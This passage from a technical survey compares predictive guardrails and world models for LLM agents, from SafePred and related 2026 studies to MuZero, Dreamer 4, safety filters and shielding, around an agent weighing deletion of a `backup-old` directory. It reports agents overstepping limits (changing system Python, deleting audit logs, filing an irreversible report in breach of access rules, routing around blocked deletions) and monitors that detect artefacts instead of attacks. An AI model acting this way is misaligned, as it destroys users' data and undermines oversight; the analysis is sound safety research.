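The evidence for passing doubt along the links is weak. Without that step, PACMI made 11 errors instead of 3, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057). Without the check on the question, it made 50 errors on the 100 false-premise questions instead of 3. With only six memories per case, the model usually received the new evidence anyway, so the links could add little. They might help more on a server with thousands of notes, but somebody would have to create them first. In the test, the researchers supplied all the links.

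Unlike Doyle's system, PACMI's procedure marks "deletion is safe" for verification whenever one supporting memory fails, even if another still supports it. The benchmark couldn't reveal this weakness, because every memory linked to a replaced one really was out of date.

### Discarding too much

LLMs often drop a conclusion when one reason for it is withdrawn, even if another reason still supports it. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) told ten open models to choose the candidate with priority, or the one with the highest score if nobody had priority. In one example, B had both priority and the highest score. The researchers then withdrew B's priority, which left B the right choice because of its score. The models were right 46.7% of the time when the answer should stay the same, and 93.1% of the time when it should change. Writing out brief reasoning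 raised the first figure to 74.5%. Instructions to review the remaining evidence helped less, by 8.6 points on this task for the five models that got them. A truth maintenance system avoids this mistake if somebody has recorded both justifications.

Tidying up memories can also destroy useful ones. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 turn correct solutions to visual puzzles into general lessons and revise those lessons after every puzzle. It had solved all 19 puzzles without any memory, but after ten rounds of revision it solved only about half of them. The team had picked those puzzles because they had been solved, so a larger test with ten repeated runs is more reliable. In that test, average accuracy fell from 58.5% to 38.5%. The revisions had merged unrelated lessons and dropped the conditions under which a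 lesson applied. Agents that could keep the original records did much better than those forced to summarize. For `backup-old`, the agent should keep the result of its scheduler search along with the conclusion "unused", so it can later see what the search covered.

Beliefs about rare dangers are especially easy to discard, because signs of the danger seldom appear in recent evidence. How much the agent should lower its estimate after a month without signs depends on how often they would appear if the danger were real. Suppose there is a 5% chance that some job uses the directory. If the job would run every night and leave an entry in the log, 30 days without an entry practically rule it out. If it would run once every 90 days, a month without an entry lowers the chance only to 3.4%, and if it would run once a year, to 4.6%. A rule that deletes any belief nobody has mentioned for 30 days would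 delete the belief in all three cases.

An agent that wrongly discards the belief that data is unused has to repeat a search or quarantine the data unnecessarily, but it can destroy the data if it wrongly discards the belief that this may be the only copy. Beliefs that permit a deletion should therefore expire with time, while warnings should stay until the agent has evidence against them.

An agent can protect a warning by keeping its probability from falling below a fixed minimum. That minimum has to be below the break-even point, which is 0.1% for the danger that `backup-old` is the only copy. A minimum of 1% would block the deletion even after the agent had found a second copy and compared every file. A minimum of 0.01% would allow the deletion, and the agent could still raise the probability if the disk with the second copy failed.

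## Acting on a predicted danger

Suppose the agent's beliefs are up to date and its world model correctly predicts that deleting `backup-old` will make the nightly report fail. The prediction protects the files only if it changes what the agent does next. Designers have tried several responses to such a warning:

- Inform the agent. The agent reads the prediction and decides for itself, so it may delete the directory anyway.
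- Block the action. A separate program refuses to run the command. The disk stays full, and the agent may find another way to delete the same files.
- Ask for a revision. The program sends the action back with its reasons, and the agent can propose quarantine instead.
- Change the plan. The agent reconsiders how to free space at all, perhaps by looking for temporary files first.
- Ask a person. The agent waits until an administrator decides.

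A predictive guardrail blocks an action or sends it back because of its predicted consequences, while a reactive guardrail evaluates the action using only what is visible when the agent proposes it.

### SafePred, from safety rules to a new plan

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difference in *SAFEPRED* with a case they observed. An agent setting up Python for a project has not been told to create a virtual environment, which is a separate Python installation for one project. It tries to change the whole computer's Python version. A reactive guardrail would probably allow this, because the change gets the project's code running. But package managers and important services depend on the old version, and repairing them may require reinstalling the system. In another of their examples, which is closer to the full disk, an agent deletes old logs and leaves nothing for a later audit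 to examine.

Their guardrail, SafePred, handles a proposed action in five steps:

1. Before the task starts, an LLM reads the relevant safety documents, extracts the rules and merges duplicates. SafePred adds a general rule that every action must serve the user's goal.
2. When the agent proposes an action, another LLM prompt serves as the world model. It contains the current screen, the action, the task, the agent's plan, the rules and the most recent steps.
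3. The world model writes a short-term prediction of what will change on the screen, and a long-term prediction of whether the action advances the task, creates an obstacle that nobody can remove, or leads away from the goal. It doesn't simulate the steps in between, because Chen and colleagues consider long rollouts too unreliable.
4. The world model lists the rules that the predicted outcome would break and explains why. SafePred turns the violations into a risk score r.
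5. If r is at or below a threshold τ, the agent carries out the action. Otherwise it gets the explanation and a suggested alternative, revises its plan and proposes something else.

If the agent proposes several actions at once, it chooses among those that pass, the set {a : r(a) ≤ τ}. The algorithm limits the number of attempts but has no rule for what the agent should do if the last one fails. The agent should then stop and ask if the task involves a permanent deletion.

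In the Python case, this procedure works only if the long-term prediction includes the services that need the old version and some rule forbids breaking them. The same two conditions apply to `backup-old`. If the agent wrongly believes the directory is an unused backup, a rule against deleting live data won't stop it from deleting the directory. A rule against deleting anything without a confirmed second copy would work better, because it applies even when the agent predicts no harm.

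In one of SafePred's successes, an agent was running a script that needed an administrator's password. The world model predicted that the agent would enter a made-up password, "password", which could then end up in logs or scripts. After the warning, the agent stopped at the prompt and waited for a person to type the real one.

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on two benchmarks. OS-Harm covers desktop tasks in which the agent may make a harmful mistake or meet malicious instructions, and WASP covers websites where an attacker has planted such instructions. GPT-4o was the agent, and Qwen3-Max was the model behind both SafePred and HarmonyGuard, a reactive guardrail that also sends back corrections.

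| | OS-Harm: followed the rules, % | OS-Harm: completed the task, % | WASP: followed the rules, % | WASP: completed the task, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 87.0 | 22.0 | 54.8 | 63.1 |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 95.0 | 16.0 | 77.4 | 54.8 |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0 | 24.0 | 92.9 | 76.2 |
| SafePred | 99.0 | 35.0 | 97.6 | 97.6 |

The paper summarizes these results as over 97.6% safety and up to 21.4% better task performance than reactive guardrails. The second figure is the 21.4-percentage-point gap between SafePred and HarmonyGuard on WASP.

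Better detection probably explains little of that gap. When Chen and colleagues had each guardrail label recorded WASP steps as safe or unsafe, SafePred was right 90.6% of the time and HarmonyGuard 89.5%. SafePred's advantage more likely comes from the suggestions and revised plans that follow a warning. The test conditions also helped, because the researchers took the rules for each benchmark from the paper that introduced it. Those rules gave SafePred a good description of what the test would count as a violation, which an agent on an unfamiliar server wouldn't have.

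The evidence that SafePred prevents delayed harm, its main purpose, is thin. All the WASP attacks count as short-term risks, and only 44 OS-Harm tasks involve long-term ones. The unguarded agent followed the rules in 41 of those tasks, and SafePred's agent did so in all 44. Without long-term prediction, SafePred's agent followed them in 41, which is consistent with the prediction helping, but the difference is only three tasks. An agent with safety instructions in its prompt also followed the rules in all 44 tasks but completed only one. The paper lists a completion rate of 35.0% for SafePred on the long-term tasks, but this is the figure for all of OS-Harm. The rate calculated from the paper's other totals is 25.0%, or 11 tasks, compared with 10 for the unguarded agent.

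On OS-Harm, SafePred used about 248,000 tokens per task, compared with 133,000 without a guardrail, and took three times as long. Chen and colleagues trained a small, 8-billion-parameter world model to replace Qwen3-Max. With this model, rule-following stayed at 94%, but task completion was 23%, about the same as without a guardrail.

### Other points at which to intervene

SafePred acts after the agent proposes an action. *SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) intervenes earlier, on the server that supplies the agent's tools. It predicts the state that a tool call would lead to and removes the tools that could do harm in that state before the agent chooses its next action. If the call would lead to an unsafe state, SafeMCP blocks it. On the file server, it could hide the command for permanent deletion and leave the one for moving files.

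*JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model to summarize what the agent will probably do next and what will result, then judge whether that is safe. Training rewards a forecast both for matching what happened and for leading to a correct judgment. The finished guardrail stops the agent only if it judges an action "unsafe", so an action it calls potentially unsafe goes ahead.

For agents that operate phones, *SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) first checks the user's request and then predicts, in words, the screen that each tap would lead to. It ends the whole task at the first action it judges unsafe, which is a blunt response to an uncertain warning. One of its training examples labels a tap on the checkout button as unsafe, although the user had asked the agent to buy a T-shirt. In that situation, the agent should ask the user to confirm the purchase.

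Two other systems use different kinds of prediction. DreamGuard (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a risk-aware world model, and Pro2Guard (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) uses probabilistic model checking, a general method for calculating how likely a system is to reach a given state.

### Advice compared with a veto

Tests of a complete guardrail don't show which part of it helps. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore kept the agents the same and varied how much the predictions constrained them. In the first condition, the agent had no predictions. In the second, predictions were advisory, so the agent could consult a world model and ignore the answer. In the third, predictions were binding. A guardrail modeled on SafePred checked the agent's actions, blocked the risky ones, prompted the agent to revise them and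 checked the revisions.

Each of four models acted as both the agent and its own world model. HarnessAudit, the first of two test environments, consists of digital office work with rules about which tools, files and information the agent may use. The table gives the safety score and then the task completion score, both out of 100.

| HarnessAudit | No prediction | Advisory | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|
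| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.81 / 83.63 | 73.40 / 84.42 | 85.10 / 82.41 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.51 / 88.07 | 70.12 / 88.21 | 72.20 / 88.16 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.41 / 85.69 | 62.54 / 84.22 | 74.50 / 77.26 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.51 / 89.81 | 75.12 / 83.31 | 78.29 / 85.15 |

Using predictions as advice lowered the safety score for two models and raised it slightly for the other two. Making them a binding veto raised it for all four on these tasks, by between 2.7 and 10.1 points. For GPT-5.6-Terra, the veto raised safety by 5.78 points but lowered task completion by 4.66 points. Zhao and colleagues stress that more prediction doesn't reliably bring more safety.

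The second environment, IS-Bench, simulates household tasks, and the veto helped much less there. The share of runs in which the agent both finished the task and passed the safety checks rose from 20.4% to 33.0% for Gemini-3.7-Flash. It fell for the other three models, with the largest drop for GLM-5.3-Flash, from 28.3% to 21.2%.

Some of these differences may be due to chance. GPT-5.6-Terra never consulted the world model during the household tasks, yet its share of safe successes was 27.5% without access to predictions and 22.0% with optional access. Either offering the tool changed its behavior, or results on this benchmark can vary by more than five points between runs. On HarnessAudit, the researchers measured Qwen3.5-27B without predictions three times, and its safety score ranged from 76.81 to 78.79. The 8-point gain from binding predictions is much larger than that 2-point spread,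 but it shrank to 2.7 or 3.7 points when a different model made the predictions.

Agents used the optional predictions badly, much as Qian and colleagues found with an exact simulator. On HarnessAudit, they consulted the world model in 25% to 47% of tasks. They changed their next action after about 90% of consultations, but by the researchers' count, at most 20% of consultations turned an unsafe choice into a safe one.

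When checks could veto actions, the agent used 850,448 tokens per office task, 6.31 times as many as with no prediction. On household tasks, it used 3.15 times as many. Each blocked action required a new proposal and another check, and the guardrail's prompt repeated the history and the rules every time.

### What the agent does with a warning

In one household run, a correct warning did not prevent an unsafe action. The agent was about to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The guardrail blocked the action and recommended switching off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulated strip had no switch it could use. When the agent proposed pouring again, the world model still noted the live strip but rated the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, partly because pouring was the point of the task. The agent poured, and the run failed both its safety check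 and its final task check.

The guardrail had predicted the danger correctly but had no safe alternative that worked. The same could happen with `backup-old` if the second disk were full. The guardrail would recommend quarantine, the move would fail, and the agent would propose deletion again. The estimated risk should not fall after a precaution fails.

A prediction of no danger can also do harm. In an office task, an agent was preparing a formal compliance report that it couldn't withdraw after filing. It queried the world model, which predicted no violations, and filed the report unchanged. The evaluator found that the agent had broken a rule about which cases it could access. An agent that treats "no predicted risk" as permission may skip a check it would otherwise have run.

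Zhao and colleagues tested how much the content of a warning matters by replacing the binding guardrail's explanations with unrelated text. For Qwen3.5-27B on HarnessAudit, the safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while task completion fell from 82.4 to 71.9. The researchers take this as a sign that agents don't base their decisions on the content of the predictions. But the guardrail kept its original verdict on each action, so it could still block risky ones. Apparently the verdicts accounted for the safety, and the explanations helped the agent find permitted alternatives. Gemini-3.7-Flash scored worse on both measures with unrelated text, so for that model the explanations seem to have mattered for safety too.

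The researchers then reversed the verdicts as well, so the guardrail blocked what it had predicted to be safe and allowed what it had predicted to be risky. Qwen3.5-27B scored 90.1 for safety, higher than with correct verdicts, and 13.7 for completion. Gemini-3.7-Flash scored 100 and 4.7. Blocking alone can therefore raise a safety score, because an agent that is rarely allowed to act breaks few rules.

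In a last variation, the researchers ran each proposed action in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment, and told the agent what had happened instead of giving it a prediction. This raised the safety score of Gemini-3.7-Flash from 72.2 to 82.4, but barely changed the scores of Qwen3.5-27B (from 85.1 to 84.7) and GLM-5.3-Flash (from 74.5 to 73.8). All three models still committed violations. A sandbox run shows the result of one action under the available checks, but an agent can take a harmless step and break a rule later.

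### Accurate predictions that prevent few failures

An intervention can also spoil a run that was going well. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, describe the trade-off with a short formula. Let p be the share of tasks an agent fails when left alone. Let r be the share of those failures that interventions turn into successes, and d the share of successes that they turn into failures. The success rate then changes by

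Δ = p·r − (1 − p)·d

This is positive only if p > d / (r + d). If interventions rescue failing runs at the same rate as they ruin good ones, they help only an agent that fails more than half the time. Prediction accuracy isn't in the formula, but it affects d, because fewer false alarms mean fewer interruptions of good runs. However, r also depends on what the agent does after the interruption.

Vasudev and colleagues trained a small model to predict from an agent's steps whether the agent would fail. On new tasks, its area under the ROC curve (AUROC) was 0.94, meaning that it gave a step from a failing run a higher risk than a step from a successful run 94% of the time. When the predicted risk passed 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning. It could intervene up to three times per task. The table compares each agent's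 success rate without the system to its rate with the best of the four versions they tried.

| Success, % | Qwen-3-8B | GLM-4.7 | MiniMax-M2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (questions that need several facts) | 57.0 → 54.7 | 70.3 → 70.3 | 64.0 → 38.5 |
| GAIA (web searches and other tools) | 18.9 → 14.5 | 34.4 → 31.1 | 46.7 → 16.7 |
| ALFWorld (household text game) | 5.8 → 8.6 | 14.7 → 15.8 | 16.1 → 16.6 |

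Interventions helped only on ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always failed anyway, and only Qwen-3-8B's gain was clearly more than chance. On HotPotQA, all the damage came from interventions in the first two steps, in runs where the agent would have succeeded immediately. Undoing a single action often led the agent to drop a correct answer and start an unnecessary search. The search triggered more interventions, and the agent rarely recovered.

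Using the trained model to time interventions made little difference. In a separate comparison on HotPotQA, Qwen-3-8B succeeded 51% of the time when the model chose the interventions, 49% with the same number of interventions at random, and 57% without interventions. Vasudev and colleagues also estimated that a perfect predictor, which would intervene only in runs that would otherwise fail, would raise success by 4.0 to 7.7 points. Since such a predictor never interrupts a run that would have succeeded, d is zero, and the interventions must have rescued only about 11% to 18% of the correctly predicted failures.

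Better prediction is therefore not enough. *Goal-Drift Probes* describes a method that reads a small model's internal activations and predicts failure on ALFWorld three steps ahead, with a reported AUROC of 0.989. By the reasoning above, even that accuracy would save few runs if the agent doesn't know what to do differently.

Xiong and colleagues found something similar with JANUS. When they replaced their guardrail's own forecast with a correct summary of the future, the average rate of harmful outcomes on three benchmarks fell only from 7.2% to 5.2%. When they rewarded forecasts for accuracy alone during training, the rate rose from 7.2% to 14.5%, and the share of harmless tasks the agent completed fell from 68.0% to 35.1%. A plausible explanation for these worse results is that an accurate forecast can leave out what matters, though the exact figures are uncertain because they trained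 each version only once.

The formula counts every failure equally, which makes interventions look worse than they are when some failures are disasters. Suppose each rescued run avoids a loss L and each ruined one costs C. Interventions then pay if

p > d·C / (r·L + d·C)

In a 50-task pilot on ALFWorld, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so without these weights the agent would have to fail more than 82% of the time for intervening to help. With the earlier payoffs for `backup-old`, C is 5 and L is 95 if a nightly job needs the files, which lowers the threshold to 20%. If the directory is the only copy, L is 995 and the threshold is 2.3%. A veto on deletion should also do better than the ALFWorld interventions, since a command that never runs can't destroy anything.

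Vasudev and colleagues suggest estimating p, r and d before deployment with a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, run with and without interventions. Such a pilot requires few resources and would have exposed the large losses with MiniMax-M2.1. It is less precise for agents that rarely succeed. The ALFWorld agent completed about 11% of its tasks, so each run of the pilot contained only five or six successes for estimating d. A pilot of this size is also unlikely to include a disaster that occurs once in 1,000 tasks.

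Where interventions do more harm than good, one recommendation is to let the agent complete the task twice and keep the better result. When the better result was always chosen, this raised success on HotPotQA by 6.7 to 11 points, more than perfect prediction did. It doesn't help with a permanent deletion on a live server, because the first attempt may already have destroyed the files.

### What a fair test has to report

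A test of a predictive guardrail should report safety and task completion separately, for the same tasks with and without the guardrail. Combining them into one score can hide a useless guardrail. Yu and colleagues use a combined score with an adjustable weight for SeerGuard. In Zhao and colleagues' results for Gemini-3.7-Flash, an average with 80% of the weight on safety would give the reversed guardrail 80.9 and the normal one 75.4, although the reversed one prevented nearly all the work.

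The change in the average also doesn't show how many runs the guardrail saved from failure and how many it caused to fail. A test should report these counts separately, along with how serious the failures were. Preventing one loss of irreplaceable data can justify delaying many cleanups, but not if the guardrail also causes such losses, for instance by interrupting a move halfway through.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of danger predictions. If 5% of an agent's steps are risky, a predictor that never gives a warning is right 95% of the time. Several of the seven models that Zhao and colleagues tested had a milder form of this problem. Their overall accuracy stayed fairly high, but they missed many risky steps, especially when predicting further ahead. A test should therefore report missed dangers and false alarms at each prediction horizon.

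It should also confirm that the guardrail detects the danger itself rather than something that accompanies it in the test data. *The Probe Detected the Banner, Not the Attack* describes a monitor that separated attacked web pages from clean ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.998). But the labels recorded only whether a page contained the visible overlay that carried the malicious instructions, so the score didn't show that the monitor recognized attacks. A guardrail for file deletion could similarly learn to flag the word "delete" rather than dangerous deletions.

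Comparing the guardrail with simpler interventions shows whether its predictions matter. One version should block actions at random, as often as the guardrail does. Another should keep the guardrail's verdicts but remove the explanations. A third should supply the true outcome, to show how much more accurate predictions could help. Since binding checks can use six times as many tokens, the unguarded agent should also get the same token budget, to spend on read-only probes or a second look at its plan. Each version needs several runs because some of these scores vary considerably by chance.

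Finally, the test has to continue long enough for delayed harm to appear. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that current benchmarks mostly test for immediate violations. In the full-disk example, the test has to run the server at least until the nightly report is due, and record what the agent did after its last rejected proposal and how often it had to ask a person.

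## Comparison with model-based planning

Every design described so far is model-based planning, because it chooses actions using a model of how the world responds. Control engineers and game programmers did this for decades before LLMs were used to predict web pages. Their planners usually run many more simulations, and some come with proofs that the plan will work or at least stay safe. Those proofs depend on knowing how wrong the model can be, which nobody knows for a model that writes its predictions in words.

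### Planning several steps and taking one

Engineers developed model predictive control in the 1970s for oil refineries and chemical plants, where a controller might have to keep a reactor hot without exceeding a pressure limit. At each step t, the controller looks for the k actions that minimize

Σᵢ c(ŝₜ₊ᵢ, aₜ₊ᵢ) + F(ŝₜ₊ₖ), for i from 0 to k − 1

Here c is the cost of one step, such as the fuel used, and F estimates the cost of everything after the horizon. The world model predicts each state from the one before, ŝₜ₊ᵢ₊₁ = M(ŝₜ₊ᵢ, aₜ₊ᵢ). The controller rejects any plan that breaks a limit. It carries out only the first action of the plan it chooses, measures the result and solves the problem again. *A talk on world models* calls this a receding horizon.

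WebDreamer follows the same loop but compares only a few candidates that an LLM proposed. When M is a set of equations, a numerical solver can calculate how a small change in each action would affect the total cost, and then improve the whole sequence at once.

Engineers can also prove that the controller won't run out of permissible plans. They require each plan to end in a state from which a simple backup controller could stay within the limits indefinitely. If the model is exact and the controller has a permissible plan now, it will have one at the next step too, because it can take the old plan, drop the action it has just taken, and add one step of the backup controller at the end. On a file server, the backup controller could pause every job that writes to the disk. WebDreamer has no such requirement, so its first step can leave it with only bad second steps.

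### Tree search in a learned model

Numerical solvers of this kind work best on smooth quantities such as temperature. For discrete choices such as chess moves, Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of possible futures one simulation at a time. POMCP does this with a supplied simulator. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which learns its own simulator.

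MuZero has three networks. One turns past observations into a hidden state, which is a set of numbers with no fixed meaning. Another takes a hidden state and an action and returns the next hidden state and the immediate reward. The last one estimates, from a hidden state, which actions look promising and how well things will go from there. In each simulation, MuZero starts from the current position and repeatedly picks the action with the highest value of

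Q(s, a) + P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)) · [c₁ + ln((N(s) + c₂ + 1) / c₂)]

Q is the action's average result so far, rescaled to between 0 and 1. P is the probability the network assigned to the action before any search. N(s, a) counts how many times the search has tried the action, and N(s) is the total for all actions in that state. As in POMCP, each simulation adds a state to the tree and updates the averages, but here a network estimates the new state's value. After the last simulation, MuZero favors the action it tried most often.

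Suppose an agent used this formula on the full disk. After 100 simulations, it has tried deletion 90 times, with an average value of 0.70, and quarantine 10 times, with an average value of 0.65. The network had given deletion a probability of 0.8 and quarantine 0.2. With MuZero's constants, c₁ = 1.25 and c₂ = 19,652, deletion scores 0.81 and quarantine 0.88, so the next simulation tries quarantine even though its average is lower.

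However, the search depends heavily on the initial probabilities. An untried action with a probability of 0.1% scores less than 0.04 even after 800 simulations, so the search will probably never try it. If the network had learned from logs in which nobody quarantines anything, the agent could run hundreds of simulations without considering the safer option.

At Go, chess and shogi, MuZero matched AlphaZero, an earlier program that was given the rules. On 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041% of a human tester's, compared with 1,921% for the best previous program. It ran 800 simulations per move in the board games and 50 in the Atari games.

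More search helped MuZero much less in Atari, where its model was probably less accurate, than in Go. In Go, the trained program kept improving when it searched up to 100 times longer than it had in training. In Atari, scores rose until about 100 simulations, then leveled off and dipped slightly. MuZero played Atari well even with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy without looking ahead. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the policy had already learned most of what the search would have found.

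MuZero's hidden state only has to support predictions of rewards, values and good actions. MuZero therefore doesn't have to model every pixel, but a person can't read a rollout to see what went wrong. If an agent trained this way managed a file server and were rewarded only for free space, nothing in training would make the hidden state record which programs use `backup-old`.

MuZero also checks which moves are legal only at the start of each search. Deeper in the tree, it relies on the network having learned not to suggest moves that never occur. This works after millions of games, but the LLMs that Chen and Chen tested had no comparable practice and often described impossible actions as successful. MuZero's model is also deterministic, and the team did not address games with hidden information, such as poker. A file server has both chance events and hidden facts.

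### Practicing in imagination

Dreamer runs its simulations in advance. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) describe the latest version, Dreamer 4, in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. They first trained a video model on 2,541 hours of people playing Minecraft to predict the next image after each mouse movement or key press. The same network then learned to imitate the players and predict rewards for 20 subtasks. Finally, the agent practiced inside the video model, where reinforcement learning improved its policy without any contact with the real game.

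In 1,000 one-hour test games, the agent found a diamond in 0.7%, or about seven games. Finding one takes more than 20,000 actions, and earlier agents had done it only by practicing in the real game. The agent made an iron pickaxe in 29% of the games, compared with 11% for an agent built on Google's vision-language model Gemma 3 and trained to imitate players. A person playing inside the video model could complete 14 of 16 test tasks, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. But the model uses only the last 9.6 seconds of video, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed for no reason.

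When Dreamer 4 plays the real game, it follows its policy without running rollouts, so like Dyna it is a reactive agent in the sense used here. Such an agent may have learned during training that deleting old directories is risky, but it doesn't simulate a particular deletion before carrying it out.

Some of its design choices matter for agents that do. Hafner and colleagues trained the video model on ordinary play rather than on the selected successful clips, which would have made its predictions too optimistic. An LLM fine-tuned on records of successful cleanups would probably have the same flaw. They also kept information about the current task from reaching the predictions directly, so the task can affect them only through the actions. SafePred's world model, by contrast, has the task and the agent's plan in its prompt. That helps it judge whether an action serves the goal, but may also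 lead it to predict the result the agent intends.

Dreamer 4 also ignores the size of gains and losses in a way that would be dangerous on a file server. In the reinforcement learning stage, it makes imagined actions more likely if they turned out better than expected and less likely if they turned out worse, no matter how large the difference. This avoids the need to rescale rewards across tasks. Suppose that, with the earlier payoffs for `backup-old`, half the rollouts delete the directory and half quarantine it. The average result is 0. Both actions do better than that in the 95% of cases where nobody uses the files, and worse in the other 5%. The update would therefore treat them alike, although deleting can lose 1,000 units and quarantining only 5.

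Dreamer 4 also gives little weight to distant rewards. It discounts rewards by a factor of 0.997 per step, and the game runs at 20 steps per second, so a reward one minute away counts for less than 3% of its value. This is presumably one reason the agent works through subtasks instead of aiming directly for a diamond.

Hafner and Yan have since founded Embo, a robotics company (Faisal, 2026, *Ex-DeepMind Duo's Robot-Brain Startup Embo Raises $110 Million Seed*). Embo's launch announcement (2026) describes a robot that practices motor skills in "diverse imagined scenarios" to prepare for unexpected situations. This is again training in imagination, and the announcement includes no results and does not describe simulating individual actions before the robot takes them.

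### What changes when the model writes in words

| | Model predictive control | MuZero | Dreamer 4 | LLM designs such as WebDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | Measured quantities | Hidden numbers without a fixed meaning | Compressed video frames | Text or screenshots |
| Source of the dynamics | Equations, often fitted to measurements | The program's own games | Recordings of people playing | Mostly an LLM's general training |
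| Reward | A cost function an engineer wrote | The game's score or result | Learned from labeled recordings | An LLM's ratings |
| Simulations per decision | One optimization over all permissible plans | 50 or 800 | None, since all of them happen in training | Often between 3 and 20 |
| Guarantee | Stays within its limits if the model's error has a known bound | Finds the best plan in its model, given unlimited search | None for the real world | None |

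The main advantage of an LLM is that it can make predictions about a server it has never seen. MuZero learned Atari from 20 billion frames, but nobody will let an agent learn which directories matter by deleting them on a working server.

State representation is a weak point of the LLM designs. Li and colleagues distinguish states written as free text from structured records and executable code. LLMs handle free text most easily, but it does little to keep a description consistent or complete. An LLM can predict that `backup-old` is gone and, two steps later, that the nightly report has read files from it as usual. A program that tracks files would stop with an error at that point. Li and colleagues also report that short descriptions of what changed, the format WebDreamer uses, work about as well as full page code for looking a step or two ahead, but get worse fastest over longer rollouts.

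According to *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026), which reran WebDreamer, the system's published code also doesn't show the world model any of the steps the agent has already taken. If the agent read the schedule for the nightly report five steps ago, the simulation of the deletion can't take it into account. The rerun added this history. It simulated each of three candidate actions three times and rated each simulation ten times, so each decision required nine rollouts and 90 ratings.

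The study found that agents gain little from a world model when they already have tutorials. This roughly agrees with R-WoM, where simulation brought small gains to agents with tutorials.

In the rerun, one model, Qwen3-VL-32B, proposed the actions, predicted their results and rated them. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, compares Dreamer 4's training to that of LLMs, since both start with a large set of human data and continue with reinforcement learning on generated experience. But it notes that in an LLM, the policy and the world model are the same. A mistake in what the LLM has learned about the world therefore affects both the actions it chooses and the results it predicts.

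Classical planners can say how much a slightly wrong model costs them. Suppose that in every state, the model's probability for any set of next states is off by at most ε, and that each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. After i steps, the error in those probabilities is at most iε. Over k steps, the model therefore misjudges the value of any plan by at most

ε(0 + 1 + … + (k − 1)) = εk(k − 1)/2

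The plan that scores best in the model can be worse than the actual best plan by at most twice that amount. With ε = 1% and ten steps, this is 0.9 out of a possible 10. The bound grows with the square of the horizon, so at 100 steps it is 99 out of a possible 100, which makes it practically useless.

The condition has to hold in every state, including the unusual ones that a search for good plans tends to find. Tests of LLM world models measure average accuracy instead. Li and colleagues cite trained models that predict single steps in ALFWorld correctly about 99% of the time, but the remaining 1% could be wrong by any amount, and those errors could cluster around the actions that do the most damage.

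### Actions that leave a safe way out

Some planners only stop dangerous actions. The control engineers Kim Wabersich and Melanie Zeilinger developed one called a predictive safety filter, which sits between any controller and the machine it controls. When the controller proposes an action, the filter looks for a plan that starts with that action, stays within the limits and ends in a region known to be safe. If it finds one, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the filter makes the smallest change to the action that allows such a plan. It also keeps the last plan that passed, to fall back on if it finds no new plan at the next step.

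The filter allows for errors in the model by making the limits stricter. If each prediction is off by at most ε, and the system multiplies any existing error by at most L per step, the error after k steps is at most

ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹)

This is kε when L = 1, but about 26ε after ten steps when L = 1.2, so the filter has to be much more conservative or look fewer steps ahead.

Suppose the server has 40 GB left, its jobs write about 2 GB an hour, and this forecast is never off by more than 1 GB an hour. The agent plans to wait 14 hours before freeing any space, to see whether the nightly report reads `backup-old`. The forecast leaves 12 GB free after the wait, but in the worst case the jobs would need 42 GB, so the filter rejects this plan. It would accept a 12-hour wait, because at least 4 GB would remain and the agent could still pause the jobs.

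Shielding applies the same idea to systems with a finite number of states. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues introduced it for reinforcement learning in 2017. A program starts with all the states that satisfy a safety rule. It removes every state in which no available action is certain to keep the system inside the set, whatever the environment does, and repeats this until nothing changes. The agent may then take an action only if all its possible results lie in the remaining set. For the directory, the rule might be that live data always exists somewhere. A shield would forbid deletion as long as there might be no other copy, and allow it once the agent has confirmed one. Building a shield requires a complete list of each action's possible results, but not their probabilities.

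SafePred and the POLAR guardrail resemble these filters, but they can't offer the same assurance. A filter can leave a margin for an error of 1 GB. The predictions "the directory is gone" and "the directory is gone, and with it the only copy of live data" differ by only a few words, yet their outcomes are about 1,000 units apart in the example. Nobody has a scale for measuring the error between them. The prediction can also change when somebody rewords the prompt or runs it again.

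Statistical methods can bound how often an LLM's predictions are wrong, provided new cases resemble the test cases. A planner breaks this condition by choosing which actions to take. It tends to pick actions whose dangers the model missed, because they look safer than they are. The top-rated plan is usually overrated for the same reason. It is safer to let the LLM propose actions and flag possible dangers while an ordinary program enforces a few exact rules, such as the one requiring a second copy.

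### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed extending this kind of assurance to advanced AI. Their paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, calls for a world model that describes how an AI system's actions affect the world, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier must produce a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may also give an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

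Part of the full-disk problem would suit this approach. The specification could require that no data is deleted unless a second copy exists, and the world model could describe the file system, including its links. A verifier could then prove that a script meets the specification because it copies the files, compares the copies with the originals and only then deletes the originals. Such a proof is possible because people designed file systems with precise rules. The approach wouldn't suit predicting which colleague will need the files next month, because no comparable rules describe that.

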